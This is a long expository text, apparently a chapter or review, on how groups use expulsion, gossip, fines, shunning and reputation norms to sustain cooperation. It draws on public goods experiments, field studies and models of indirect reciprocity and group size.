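Most laboratory studies of expulsion remove the problem of proof by showing every member of a group what each of the others did. They test whether people will expel a known cheater and whether the threat of expulsion makes anyone contribute more, but not how a community finds out who cheated.

### The public goods experiment

In the usual game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and shares it equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put 16 students in each group and gave each 10 experimental dollars a round. Every dollar in the fund paid 0.2 dollars to each member, so someone who contributed a dollar got 0.2 back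 and the other 15 got 3 dollars between them. The table shows what each person earns in a round if everyone contributes either everything or nothing.

| | A contributor | A free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| **All 16 contribute** | 32 | – |
| **15 contribute** | 30 | 40 |
| **One contributes** | 2 | 12 |
| **Nobody contributes** | – | 10 |

Each student earns 8 more by keeping the money than by contributing it, whatever the others do. As with the irrigation ditch, anyone who stops contributing in protest hurts the honest members and the free-rider equally. When the students had no way to expel anyone, they contributed 67 per cent of their money in the first round, 31 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the fifteenth and last.

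### Voting people out

The experiment involved 128 students at Brown University, in eight groups. In the version with expulsion, members saw a list of everyone's contributions after each round and could vote against anyone on it, except after the last round. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group, where each member received 5 experimental dollars a round instead of 10. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar, about one US cent.

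The threat of expulsion had an effect before anyone was expelled. Groups that had already played without expulsion contributed 83 per cent in the first round once expulsion was allowed, and about 98 per cent by the twelfth. Other groups played with expulsion twice, and in the second play every remaining member contributed everything from the tenth round to the thirteenth. Those groups also expelled fewer members the second time, an average of 1.25 instead of 2.25. Even with expelled members included, average earnings in each of the 12 plays with expulsion were higher than in any of the four without.

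In the fifteenth round, when no vote would follow, contributions fell sharply. Members also cooperate until the last round and then stop in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, but only if expulsion is free or members have a little morality. At Brown expulsion cost money, so players who cared only about money, and knew this of one another, would never have voted for it. The fee was a smaller cost than the loss of the expelled members' contributions. Most of those expelled had contributed something just before the vote, on average a little over 6 dollars, which would have brought each remaining member 1.20 a round if it had continued. A member might still hope to recover the loss by frightening others into contributing, so the votes are not a pure measure of anger.

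The payoffs also gave members a reason to cheat one round early. Someone who expected everybody to keep their money in the fifteenth round would gain 8 by cheating in the fourteenth and lose only 5 by being in the poorer group afterwards. Some members did stop contributing near the end, and the others expelled several of them in the fourteenth round.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that the constant threat of expulsion kept their students from learning to trust one another. Contributions fall less at the end of experiments where members can talk or where high contributors end up together.

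In a group of 16, losing a full contributor lowers each remaining member's income from 32 to 30. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) describes an experiment in which the loss was much larger. In Bonn, 96 students played in groups of six, and each member received 0.6 for every token in the fund, so full cooperation earned each member 36 in a group of six and 30 in a group of five. Three votes were enough to expel someone from a group of six. An expelled member still received 10 tokens a round but took no further part.

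These groups nevertheless expelled 33 of the 96 people within ten rounds, nearly half of them in the first two rounds. The remaining members contributed more than 80 per cent of their tokens. The average was about 70 per cent if each expelled member is counted as contributing nothing, still well above the level without expulsion. The gain in earnings was less certain, as it was significant only at the 7 per cent level when whole groups were compared, including expelled members.

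### Gossip and temporary exclusion

Members of a lasting group can judge one another from experience. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, prevented this by regrouping 216 participants after every round, so that no two met more than once in the same game. Each group's four members had 10 points each, and every point put into a shared fund gave each member half a point.

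Everyone played three games of six rounds. In the basic game, they only contributed. In the gossip game, they could also send a note about one current partner to the people that partner would meet next. In the third game, the recipients of such notes could also vote to leave one person out for a round, and that person earned nothing in it. Out of a possible 60 points, people contributed an average of 17.5 in the basic game, 29.8 with gossip and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion. The last average includes the 15 per cent of rounds that people sat out, when they contributed nothing. Contributions still fell over the six rounds with gossip alone, but they rose when exclusion was added.

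Participants sent a note on more than 80 per cent of the occasions when they could, and the less someone had contributed, the more notes others wrote about them. Ali and Miller argue that victims will instead hide what happened to them, but in their model a victim keeps quiet because he is about to deal with the listener and can profit from her ignorance. In this experiment, the writer of a note was never in the group that received it, so writers lost nothing by being honest. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about communities in which the victim and the listener also do business with each other.

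### Who is expelled, and whether they reform

Groups mostly voted out low contributors. At Brown, everyone expelled was either the group's lowest contributor or the second lowest, expelled together with the lowest. Feinberg and colleagues found that groups never excluded their highest contributor. Receiving votes, even too few for expulsion, led members to contribute more in the next round. Surprisingly, people at Brown who contributed less on average cast more votes against low contributors than higher contributors did.

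In the gossip experiment, people who came back after a round of exclusion contributed 2.86 points more than they had before it, while others raised their contributions by 0.26 points over the same period. Part of that difference would probably have appeared without any exclusion, because the voters had picked people whose contributions were unusually low and who had the most room to increase them.

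Returning to the group that voted for the exclusion could be harder. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, studied this with 208 participants in Lyon. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds and began each round with a shared account holding 20 units for every active member. Members could take up to 20 units for themselves, and each unit they left paid everyone 0.4 units. Two votes excluded a member, who received 10 units a round while away. Exclusion lasted one round in some groups and three in others, and in the rest members also voted on its length.

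| Length of exclusion | Average units taken | Average earnings, everyone | Average earnings, those not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No exclusion** | 16.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| **One round** | 10.1 | 21.6 | 24.8 |
| **Three rounds** | 5.0 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| **Chosen by vote** | 7.3 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

The threat of exclusion greatly reduced taking, but average earnings across all members did not change significantly. Members who stayed in the group earned more, and those outside it earned less. If a group excluded two members at once, the remaining pair no longer gained by cooperating, since a unit left in the account paid them only 0.8 in total.

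People who had been excluded took less when they returned. When the rules fixed the length of exclusion, people excluded for three rounds took about 4 units less on their return than those excluded for one, after adjusting for their earlier behaviour. When the group chose the length, people returning from longer exclusions took about 3 units more than those returning from one round.

Some excluded members sought revenge when they returned. When exclusion always lasted one round, 43 per cent of returning members immediately voted to exclude everybody else. When the group could have chosen a longer exclusion but settled on one round, only 8 per cent did so, compared with 46 per cent of those excluded for three rounds. Solda and Villeval conclude that people respond to the intention behind an exclusion as well as its length, and may take a short one as a sign of forgiveness. The 8 per cent figure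 fits this conclusion well. The comparison with long exclusions is weaker evidence, because groups gave those to the worst and most persistent takers, who may have been more inclined to retaliate anyway.

### Expulsion compared with fines

Expulsion deprives a group of whatever the outcast would have contributed, which may be nothing. In the better-known experiments on punishment, members stay together but can pay to reduce one another's earnings, so each penalty leaves both the punisher and the punished with less money. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) showed that people punish free-riders heavily even when punishing brings them no material gain, and that free-riders are punished more the further they fall below the group's standard. Reviewing this work, Maier-Rigaud and colleagues note that such punishment can raise contributions almost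 to the maximum without significantly improving earnings, once the penalties are subtracted.

Individuals can also use fines against cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with participants from 16 cities and found that in some of them people often punished those who had contributed more than themselves. A voting rule offers some protection against this. A few of the students at Brown voted against high contributors, but a single vote among 16 has no effect, whereas a single fine takes money from its target. The protection disappears if a majority resents high contributors, or if one vote is enough to expel someone, as in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model.

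*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests of fines so far. The team varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (from 2 to 20) and length (from 1 to 30 rounds), whereas earlier researchers usually changed one or two at a time. The team ran 360 versions with 7,100 participants and compared each version that allowed fines with an otherwise identical one that did not.

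Fines raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully. The effect on earnings varied widely between games. In one cluster of similar games, fines raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80, and in another they lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44. A second round of experiments, with 20 new pairs of games, gave a similar spread.

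Alsobay and colleagues built a statistical model to predict how a group would do with fines, and whether members could talk mattered most to its predictions. Withholding accurate information about communication damaged the predictions more than three times as much as withholding any other feature. Longer games made fines more useful only if members could talk. The harm a fine did relative to its price, which many earlier researchers had studied, made almost no difference to the predictions. Talk may matter because it lets members agree on whom to punish and how much, as in the model of coordinated punishment by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, but the experiment did not test this.

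None of the 360 versions allowed expulsion, so any comparison with it has to draw on separate experiments. Expulsion clearly raised overall earnings in the groups of 16 and probably did in the groups of six. In groups of four, it raised them only towards the end of the gossip experiment and not at all in Lyon. These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but it makes sense that expulsion would help larger groups more, since losing one member removes a quarter of a group of four but only a sixteenth of a group of 16. As long as everyone can see who contributed, expelling someone does less harm to a larger group.

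People also seem willing to live under a rule that permits exclusion. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2020) let groups decide whether to adopt such a rule, and many did, even when this reduced every member's starting money.

### Shunning in small societies

Students who pay to punish others in a laboratory might not do so at home, where the target knows who they are and has relatives who could retaliate. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, made this argument in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012). Guala uses "weak reciprocity" to mean responses that benefit the person who makes them, such as withdrawing help from a cheater. Strong reciprocity includes punishing a cheater at a loss to oneself, even when the two will never meet again.

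Guala accepts what he calls the narrow reading of the punishment experiments, that they measure a real disposition. He rejects the wide reading, that they also reproduce the mechanism that keeps people cooperating outside the laboratory. He argues that there is no evidence that costly punishment enforces cooperation in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists have studied. He adds that historical communities typically solved problems of cooperation with institutions that coordinated punishment and made it less burdensome.

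Polly Wiessner's *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005) analyses 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, a traditionally foraging people of the Kalahari, to see how they enforced norms and what they lost by doing so. They mostly enforced norms by talking, from jokes and mockery to harsh criticism, and rarely used violence. Several people often joined in, so that no single critic had to face the offender's anger alone. Like the votes at Brown that fell short of expulsion, this talk let offenders learn what the others thought while they could still change their behaviour.

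Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably plays a part outside the laboratory too. One difficulty is that a successful threat leaves little to observe. Someone who watched only rounds 10 to 13 of a second play at Brown would have seen every remaining member contribute everything, and might have concluded that the threat of expulsion was unimportant. It is also hard to judge how much a critic stands to lose, since a sharp remark takes no effort but can end a friendship or start a feud.

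Guala's argument is stronger against the lone punisher who accepts a serious loss than against punishment in general. The expulsion experiments do not depend on such a punisher, because their participants acted together and the fee at Brown was a cent each.

### Sanctions in Kenyan schools

If shunning works by cutting off valuable relationships, it should work badly between people who have few dealings with each other. Miguel and Gugerty (2005), in *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya*, studied rural primary schools in western Kenya that depended partly on money from local parents. Schools in ethnically mixed areas raised less and had worse facilities than schools in more uniform areas. Records of school meetings also showed fewer attempts in mixed areas to pressure parents who had not paid.

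Miguel and Gugerty's explanation is that people can shame or shun members of their own ethnic group but have little power over anyone else. A parent who does not trade, worship or marry with the neighbours across the road loses little if they stop speaking to him, and the people he deals with often do not take those neighbours' side.

The study is observational, and mixed communities could raise less money for other reasons, such as disagreement about what a school should teach. The ethnic pattern of settlement was much older than the school budgets, so poor schools probably did not cause the mixing. The finding is also about how divided a community is, rather than how large. Shunning a cheater may be harder in a small village with two separate social circles than in a larger one where everybody's dealings overlap.

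### Beyond small groups with visible contributions

The experiments give good evidence that people will expel low contributors at some loss to themselves, and that the threat of expulsion raises contributions. The evidence comes from groups of up to 16 people who saw exactly what each member paid, and whose votes took effect without anyone having to confront the person expelled. Most of those expelled had nowhere better to go. Exclusion is also impossible for some shared goods. A village can close a farmer's sluice, but as Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out, no community can shut one member out of clean air or national defence.

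Accurate information about each member's choices may matter most to whether expulsion works. In *Ostracism and imperfect observability of individual behavior in common pool resources* (2026), Carlos Chavez, James Murphy and John Stranlund note that earlier experiments on ostracism typically gave members perfect information about one another's choices. Their plan, registered in the AEA RCT Registry in April, is to test expulsion without it. Six people will share a resource for 40 rounds and can vote to expel whoever takes too much. In some groups, the report that members receive about each person's take will be correct only 75 per cent of the time, and in others only 50 per cent.

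Even with the more accurate reports, a strict expulsion rule would be dangerous. If all six people took nothing, every error would make an innocent person look guilty. A member watching the other five would see at least one apparent offender in about 76 per cent of rounds, or 97 per cent with the less accurate reports. A group that expelled someone each time would soon have nobody left to cooperate with. Members could instead judge by a run of reports, but they would have to stay together long enough to collect one.

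## Exclusion by third parties: reputation and records

In a large population, two people may deal with each other only once, and most of those who could exclude a cheater have never met him. They can judge him only by what they know of how he treated others. Helping or refusing someone on that basis is called indirect reciprocity.

Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. A farmer who mends a passing stranger's cart gets nothing back from the stranger, but neighbours who hear of it may help the farmer later. The neighbours have to keep track of dealings they took no part in, and Nowak argues that people need language to gather and share this information.

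### Image scoring

In the usual model of exchange, each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient, who may never meet again. The donor either does the recipient a favour or refuses. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple rule for this game, called image scoring. Observers think better of a donor who helps and worse of one who refuses, and donors help only recipients with a good reputation. In the simplest version, only a person's last act as donor affects their reputation.

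Suppose a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q, and helps anyone whose reputation they don't know. Over one turn in each role, someone who always helps nets 3 − 1 = 2. Someone who always refuses gets help only from donors who don't know their reputation, which is worth 3(1 − q) on average. The helper gains more if 2 > 3(1 − q), so q must exceed 1/3. Nowak gives the general condition as q > c/b. It has the same form as the condition for direct reciprocity, with the chance of knowing a partner's reputation in place of the chance of meeting again.

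Population size matters here only through q. If each person can keep track of 150 others, and partners are drawn at random from the whole population, q exceeds 1/3 only when the population is below about 450. Gossip and written records can raise q without anyone having to remember more.

But the calculation assumes that donors refuse people with a bad reputation, and under image scoring it is against their interest to do so. Suppose everybody knows that Paul has refused to help an honest neighbour. Chance now picks Maria, who has a good reputation, as Paul's donor. If she refuses, she saves 1, but observers note only that she refused, and she gets a bad reputation too. She keeps it until she is next a donor. Since each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, she can expect to be a recipient once before then. A good reputation is therefore worth one favour, or b. Glynatsi, Hilbe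 and Murase (2025) show this for a wider class of rules in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Maria would save 1 and lose 3 by refusing Paul, so she does better to help him. If everyone reasons as she does, Paul loses nothing by cheating.

If donors refuse on principle anyway, undeserved bad reputations spread. A donor who refuses someone with an undeserved bad reputation gets a bad reputation for it, and so does the next donor who refuses that donor. If observers mistake help for refusal as often as they mistake refusal for help, the equation that Glynatsi and colleagues use for the spread of reputations implies that half the population will end up with a bad reputation, however rare the mistakes are. If the only mistakes are failed attempts to help, good reputations die out. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites two earlier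 analyses that also found that image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation once such failures occur.

Observers can partly repair image scoring by overlooking some refusals. If they overlook two thirds of them, a donor who refuses saves 1 and has a one-in-three chance of losing 3, so helping and refusing are equally good. This rule, called generous scoring, is the counterpart of generous tit-for-tat and has the same rate of forgiveness, 1 − c/b. Departing from it doesn't change a player's expected payoff, so other strategies can spread by chance.

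### Justified refusal

A better fix is for observers to consider whom the donor refused. Two such rules, simple standing and stern judging, differ only in how observers judge a donor who helps someone with a bad reputation.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps a good recipient** | Good | Good | Good |
| **Refuses a good recipient** | Bad | Bad | Bad |
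| **Refuses a bad recipient** | Bad | Good | Good |
| **Helps a bad recipient** | Good | Good | Bad |

Under simple standing, Maria can refuse Paul and keep her good reputation, so she saves 1 and loses nothing. Under stern judging she has an even stronger reason to refuse, because she would lose 4 by helping him, 1 from the favour and 3 from her reputation. Paul can regain his good reputation, worth 3, by giving up 1 to help somebody with a good reputation the next time he is a donor.

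Mistakes no longer spread, because donors keep their good reputation when they refuse someone with an undeserved bad one. If observers misjudge one act in a hundred, about 1 per cent of people have a bad reputation at any time, compared with half under image scoring.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for every rule that works in this way, letting observers consider the donor's own reputation as well as the recipient's. An observer then judges eight kinds of act as good or bad, and a donor chooses whether to help in four situations, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. Eight of these, which researchers call the leading eight, keep cooperation almost complete when mistakes are rare and resist invasion by any rare alternative. None of the eight judges a donor by the act alone, and only two, simple standing and stern judging, ignore the donor's earlier reputation.

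According to Glynatsi and colleagues, under all eight rules people with good reputations help one another and keep their good reputations by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient gets a bad reputation, but a good donor can refuse a bad recipient without losing their good reputation. Someone with a bad reputation can regain a good one by helping a good recipient. The rules differ on donors who help a bad recipient, and on what should happen when two people with bad reputations meet.

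When everyone shares the same judgements, these rules can tolerate a good deal of error. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues find that cooperation is stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)],

where μ is the share of judgements that come out wrong, e the share of intended favours that fail, and d the share of refusals that pass for help. If all three are 10 per cent, b/c has to exceed about 1.54, well below the 3 of the running example. If wrong judgements are the only errors, cooperation there remains stable until they reach one in three.

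Stern judging has done better than simple standing in many simulations, even though the two have the same minimum ratio. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this is because players lose more by departing from stern judging than from simple standing, as Maria would if she helped Paul.

It is less certain that people judge this way. Glynatsi and colleagues consider human behaviour largely consistent with the four principles, but they report mixed evidence on whether people see a justified refusal as justified, which is the judgement that separates the leading eight from image scoring.

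### What a record has to show

Economists have studied the same difficulty by asking what a partner's record must contain. A first-order record shows only the person's own past acts, while a second-order record also shows what each partner did in the same meeting. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) compares the two in a very large population whose members meet at random, eventually leave, and know nothing about a partner except the record.

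In their model both partners choose at once, as in the original favour game. When Paul cheated, his record gained an entry showing that he refused and his partner helped. When Maria later meets Paul, both refuse, and her record gains an entry showing that neither helped. Others can tell from Paul's refusal in that meeting that Maria did nothing wrong, without looking up his reputation. A second-order record can therefore serve the same purpose as standing with less information.

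Clark and colleagues use this to build an equilibrium. People in good standing help one another and refuse anyone in bad standing, while people in bad standing refuse everybody. A cheater returns to good standing after a set number of meetings in which both sides refused. In the favour game, even one such meeting lowers a patient cheater's payoff by 2, while cheating gains 1. As lives grow long and recording errors become rare, almost everyone cooperates almost all the time, and this holds for every prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium is harsh on people who help and are let down, because they also fall into bad standing for a while.

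With first-order records, Maria's refusal of Paul looks the same as Paul's refusal of an honest neighbour, so both lead to the same later loss. In the favour game, both also save the refuser the same amount, 1. If the later loss is above 1, a player does best to help everybody, including Paul, and if it is below 1, to help nobody. Either way, players ignore their partners' records. A bad record then does its owner no harm, so refusing leads to no later loss and everybody refuses. Clark and colleagues prove that constant refusal is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any player who chose differently would do worse.

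A small change in the payoffs can reverse this result. Suppose that someone who helps a refuser loses 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because a job spoils when only one person works on it. Refusing then saves 1.5 against a refuser but only 1 against a helper. If a recorded refusal leads to a later loss of, say, 1.2, people will help those they expect to help them and refuse the rest.

Clark and colleagues work out how far this goes. On the scale from Wolitzky's survey, where mutual help is worth 1 and g is the extra gain from cheating, let l be the loss from helping a refuser. The favour game has g = l = 0.5, and the altered version has l = 0.75. First-order records can support cooperation if l exceeds g and g is below 1. If g is 1 or more, l must exceed g + g², so a game with g = 2 needs l above 6. (These conditions also assume that two partners never settle for mutual refusal when mutual help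 would be an equilibrium that suits them both better.)

When g is 1 or more, some people must help even partners they know will refuse them. In Clark and colleagues' construction, these are people one bad mark away from permanent exclusion, who will accept a loss to avoid that mark. Because they help everyone, fewer of them are excluded. Honest people then refuse fewer outcasts, and so collect fewer bad marks themselves.

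Cooperation in the favour game is possible with first-order records if players randomise. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) report in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, I* that Satoru Takahashi showed this in 2010 for players who see a partner's whole history of acts. As under generous scoring, players are indifferent between helping and refusing, so they are willing to treat partners differently. Takahashi also found strict equilibria with cooperation for games in which l exceeds g.

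Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, add a few people who follow fixed habits regardless of payoffs, and let everyone else see a small random sample of a partner's past acts. Equilibria that rest on indifference then fail, except possibly where g and l are equal, as they are in the favour game but will be in few real exchanges. If g exceeds l, only constant refusal remains an equilibrium. If l exceeds g and people see at least two past acts, cooperation can last. People help partners with no refusals in the sample, refuse some of those with one, and refuse all those with two or more.

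Heller and Mohlin find that when people can see what both sides did in the sampled meetings, cooperation is possible if a cheater gains less than half of what the victim loses. In the favour game the cheater gains 1 and the victim loses 3, so the condition holds, but it would fail if b were less than 2. The condition is stricter than the one in Clark and colleagues' result for second-order records because observers see only a sample and use it to guess what kind of person they are dealing with. Cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if people have less information, seeing how a partner treated helpers but not how the partner treated refusers, because a justified refusal then never appears on anyone's record.

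Another solution is to let people decline a meeting openly. If either player walks away, both get 0. Walking away from an honest partner forgoes 2, so nobody is tempted to do it, while walking away from a cheater avoids a loss. Clark and colleagues show that a first-order record is then sufficient if it marks refusals and ignores departures. They connect this with the dispute over whether people enforce cooperation by punishing cheaters or, as Guala argued, mostly by avoiding them. Image scoring fails partly because its model does not distinguish a neighbour who announces in spring that he will not trade work with Paul from one who accepts Paul's help and then stays at home.

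Many records do not show who was at fault. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, assume people see only whether each of a partner's past dealings succeeded. A dealing succeeds only if both sides cooperate, and sometimes fails even then. With g at 0.5, cooperation is impossible under their formula if more than one honest dealing in nine fails. If one in ten fails, both partners cooperate in at most 69 per cent of meetings.

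The damage is greater than in a fixed pair, because an honest person who refuses an outcast gets a failure on their record and may become an outcast too. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is best suited to small favours, such as advice or a job recommendation, where people gain little by cheating.

Somebody also has to supply the information. Clark and colleagues point out that a person who reports only what a partner did has no reason to lie if the report does not affect the reporter's own record. A victim who is about to deal with the listener may still prefer to keep quiet. A second-order record also needs to show what the reporter did, and it is an open question how a society could get honest reports of that.

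### Observers who disagree

The leading eight depend on everybody agreeing about who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model as one in which a central authority in effect watches everyone and assigns reputations. People who judge for themselves sometimes see different things.

Suppose Tom wrongly believes that Paul helped his neighbour. When Maria refuses Paul, the other observers approve, but Tom thinks she has cheated an honest man. Tom is her next donor and refuses her. The others, who still think well of Maria, decide that Tom is a cheater. Because Tom misjudged one act, Maria has lost a favour and he has lost his good reputation, although both followed the rule as they understood it.

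Stern judging is especially vulnerable to this. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses, unless one of them makes a further mistake. Suppose they watch every act, agree about everyone at first, and each misjudge one act in a hundred. After everyone has been a donor about 17 times, the two disagree about a quarter of the population. In the long run they disagree about half of it, however small the error rate, so their opinions match no more often than chance. A constant refuser then receives help as often as anybody else. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, the refuser nets 1.5, while someone who follows the rule nets 1. Under simple standing, by contrast, two observers who disagree about a recipient still agree about a donor who helps.

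Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations in which each person kept a private opinion of every other. Most of the "leading eight" strategies failed to evolve, and those that did could not sustain full cooperation. Schmid (2021) adds, in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, that only three of the eight persisted in competition with people who always helped and people who always refused. Stern judging and simple standing were not among the three, and cooperation typically stayed below 70 per cent.

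Even surviving norms can be vulnerable to invasion. Schmid examined a norm called consistent standing in a population of 50, with 5 per cent of observations wrong and c = 1. It resists constant refusers if b is above about 1.5 and constant helpers if b is below about 5. The running example, with b = 3, lies between these limits. But throughout this range, a strategy that differs only in condemning good donors who refuse a bad recipient can invade. When opinions diverge, selection can therefore remove the allowance for justified refusal that made the norm work.

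People may also disagree about the rule itself. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that standard models give everyone the same norm, although experiments show that norms vary from person to person. An observer who uses image scoring will condemn Maria for refusing Paul, but one who uses simple standing will not, even if both saw the same thing.

### Forgiveness, shared judgement and graded scores

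Forgiveness helps tit-for-tat players resume cooperation after accidental refusals, but it does much less here. Schmid tried two forms. In one, observers sometimes overlook a bad act, but because each decides independently when to do so, they disagree more, just as they do after errors. In the other, donors sometimes help people they consider bad, which avoids that problem but gives cheaters more favours. Only one of the leading eight benefited, when its donors helped about 8 per cent of the people they would otherwise have refused. Forgiveness did increase cooperation in a population where everyone followed the same norm, but it failed once constant refusers could compete.

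Shared judgement reduces the disagreement. Suppose a village follows stern judging with the same 1 per cent error rate, and one elder judges every act. Each villager adopts the elder's verdict one time in ten and otherwise judges alone. In the long run, two villagers disagree about roughly 19 per cent of people instead of half. The elder need not be wiser than anybody else, since the gain comes from many people adopting the same opinion. But the elder's mistakes can also spread, and a corrupt elder could make everyone shun an honest person at once.

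Gossip can bring opinions together without an elder if people understand one another's reports. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents, replacing open-ended gossip with a bare good-or-bad signal sharply reduced cooperation when the agents had no shared convention for using the signal. Even with a convention, several models did worse than with open-ended gossip. A listener can judge whether Maria was right to refuse Paul if told that she did so because he had cheated someone, but not if told only that she is "bad".

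Graded scores limit the effect of any single mistake. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, observers keep a running score for each person instead of a single label of good or bad. In Schmid's version, the score runs from −5 to 5, rises or falls by 1 with each act, and counts as good when it is above 0. One misperception rarely changes how an observer treats somebody with a long record of helping. When 5 per cent of observations were wrong, followers of each of the leading eight norms who used scores came to regard one another as good. With single labels, followers of only two of the norms did so more than 80 per cent of the time. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, published in 2025, also supports letting reputations change gradually.

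The same slowness protects cheaters. Someone with a score of 5 who alternates between refusing and helping moves between 4 and 5 and always counts as good. Over one turn in each role, this person nets 2.5 on average, while an honest player nets 2. This is another form of subtle cheating. Schmid's simulations of competing strategies did not test it, because players could choose among only three strategies: one of the leading eight, constant help and constant refusal. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds a related trade-off. The less sensitive reputations are to what people do, the higher b/c must be for cooperation to remain stable.

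People can also give up on reputation and rely on their own experience. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, note two earlier studies in which players could fake reputations. Players in those studies tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. Schmid's thesis describes simulations in which the weight players gave to third-party information could evolve. Players relied mainly on how partners had treated others when pairs met a moderate number of times and errors were rare, and mainly on their own experience with partners when pairs met many times and errors were more common. Cooperation did not evolve when meetings were few and errors frequent.

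## Group size and the difficulty of singling out a free-rider

On a shared project such as the irrigation ditch, members cannot withdraw their help from a free-rider without also withdrawing it from everyone else. Suppose n farmers maintain the ditch, and each contributor gives up 1 unit to produce 3 units of benefit, which all n share equally. In a group of ten, a contributor gets back only 0.3 units from their own contribution, a net loss of 0.7. If all ten contribute, each nets 2 units. If one does not contribute, that member gets 2.7 and the other nine net 1.7 each.

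A contributor who stops work in protest takes 0.3 from the free-rider and 0.3 from each of the eight others who did their share, so only a ninth of the harm to other members falls on the free-rider. In a group of n members the fraction is 1/(n − 1), which is all of the harm in a pair and about 1 per cent of it in a group of 100.

### Tolerant and strict reciprocators

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used a model to ask whether reciprocity could support a group project even when it is hard to single out a free-rider. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) set out a model of the same kind in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*. In it, reciprocators contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if at least a set number of members contributed in the previous round. Everyone else always free-rides.

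The table shows how much a member gains by reciprocating instead of free-riding over an average of ten rounds (δ = 0.9). It compares a tolerant rule, which requires five of the ten members to contribute, with a strict rule, which requires all ten.

| Reciprocators among the other nine | Tolerant rule (5 of 10) | Strict rule (10 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Too few to keep the project going** | −0.7 | −0.7 |
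| **Exactly one short of the number required** | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| **Enough without this member** | −7 | – |

Under the tolerant rule, reciprocating benefits a member only if their contribution is needed to sustain cooperation. Once five others contribute, a free-rider can benefit from their contributions indefinitely. The strict rule prevents this. In groups of ten, a population of strict reciprocators can keep free-riders out if δ is at least 0.26. This threshold never exceeds 1/3, however large the group.

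But a single lapse ends cooperation under the strict rule. If each member accidentally misses one round in a hundred, a group of ten gets through a round without a lapse 90 per cent of the time. A group of 100 does so 37 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,000 about once in 23,000 rounds.

Strict reciprocators also have trouble spreading when they are rare. If groups of ten form at random and one person in ten is a reciprocator, the chance that a reciprocator's nine companions are all reciprocators is one in a billion. At δ = 0.9, strict reciprocators do better than free-riders only once they make up 24 per cent of the population in groups of four, 70 per cent in groups of ten and 97 per cent in groups of 100.

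### Relatives in the same group

Reciprocators would be more likely to share a group if groups contained relatives, who tend to inherit the same strategy. Relatedness, r, measures this tendency and, when reciprocators are rare, equals the average share of a reciprocator's companions who are also reciprocators. A little relatedness is enough to start reciprocity in pairs, but Henrich and Boyd summarise the 1988 result as showing that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless relatedness is very high.

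Boyd later found a fault in that calculation. Boyd and Schonmann (2019) explain in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* that the 1988 model treated each companion as an independent draw, with probability r of being a reciprocator. Among real relatives, if one companion shares a person's strategy by descent, the others are more likely to share it too, so groups with many reciprocators form more often than independent draws would produce.

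The correction makes a large difference in the running example. Suppose r is 0.07 and reciprocators require the smallest number of contributors at which contributing yields a net benefit, which is just over a third of the group. The table shows how many rounds a group must play, on average, for rare reciprocators to do better than free-riders.

| Group size | Contributors required | Independent draws | Clustered relatives |
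|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 4 | 105 | 31 |
| **40** | 14 | over 8 million | about 330 |
| **Very large** | a third | no number is enough | about 1,230 |

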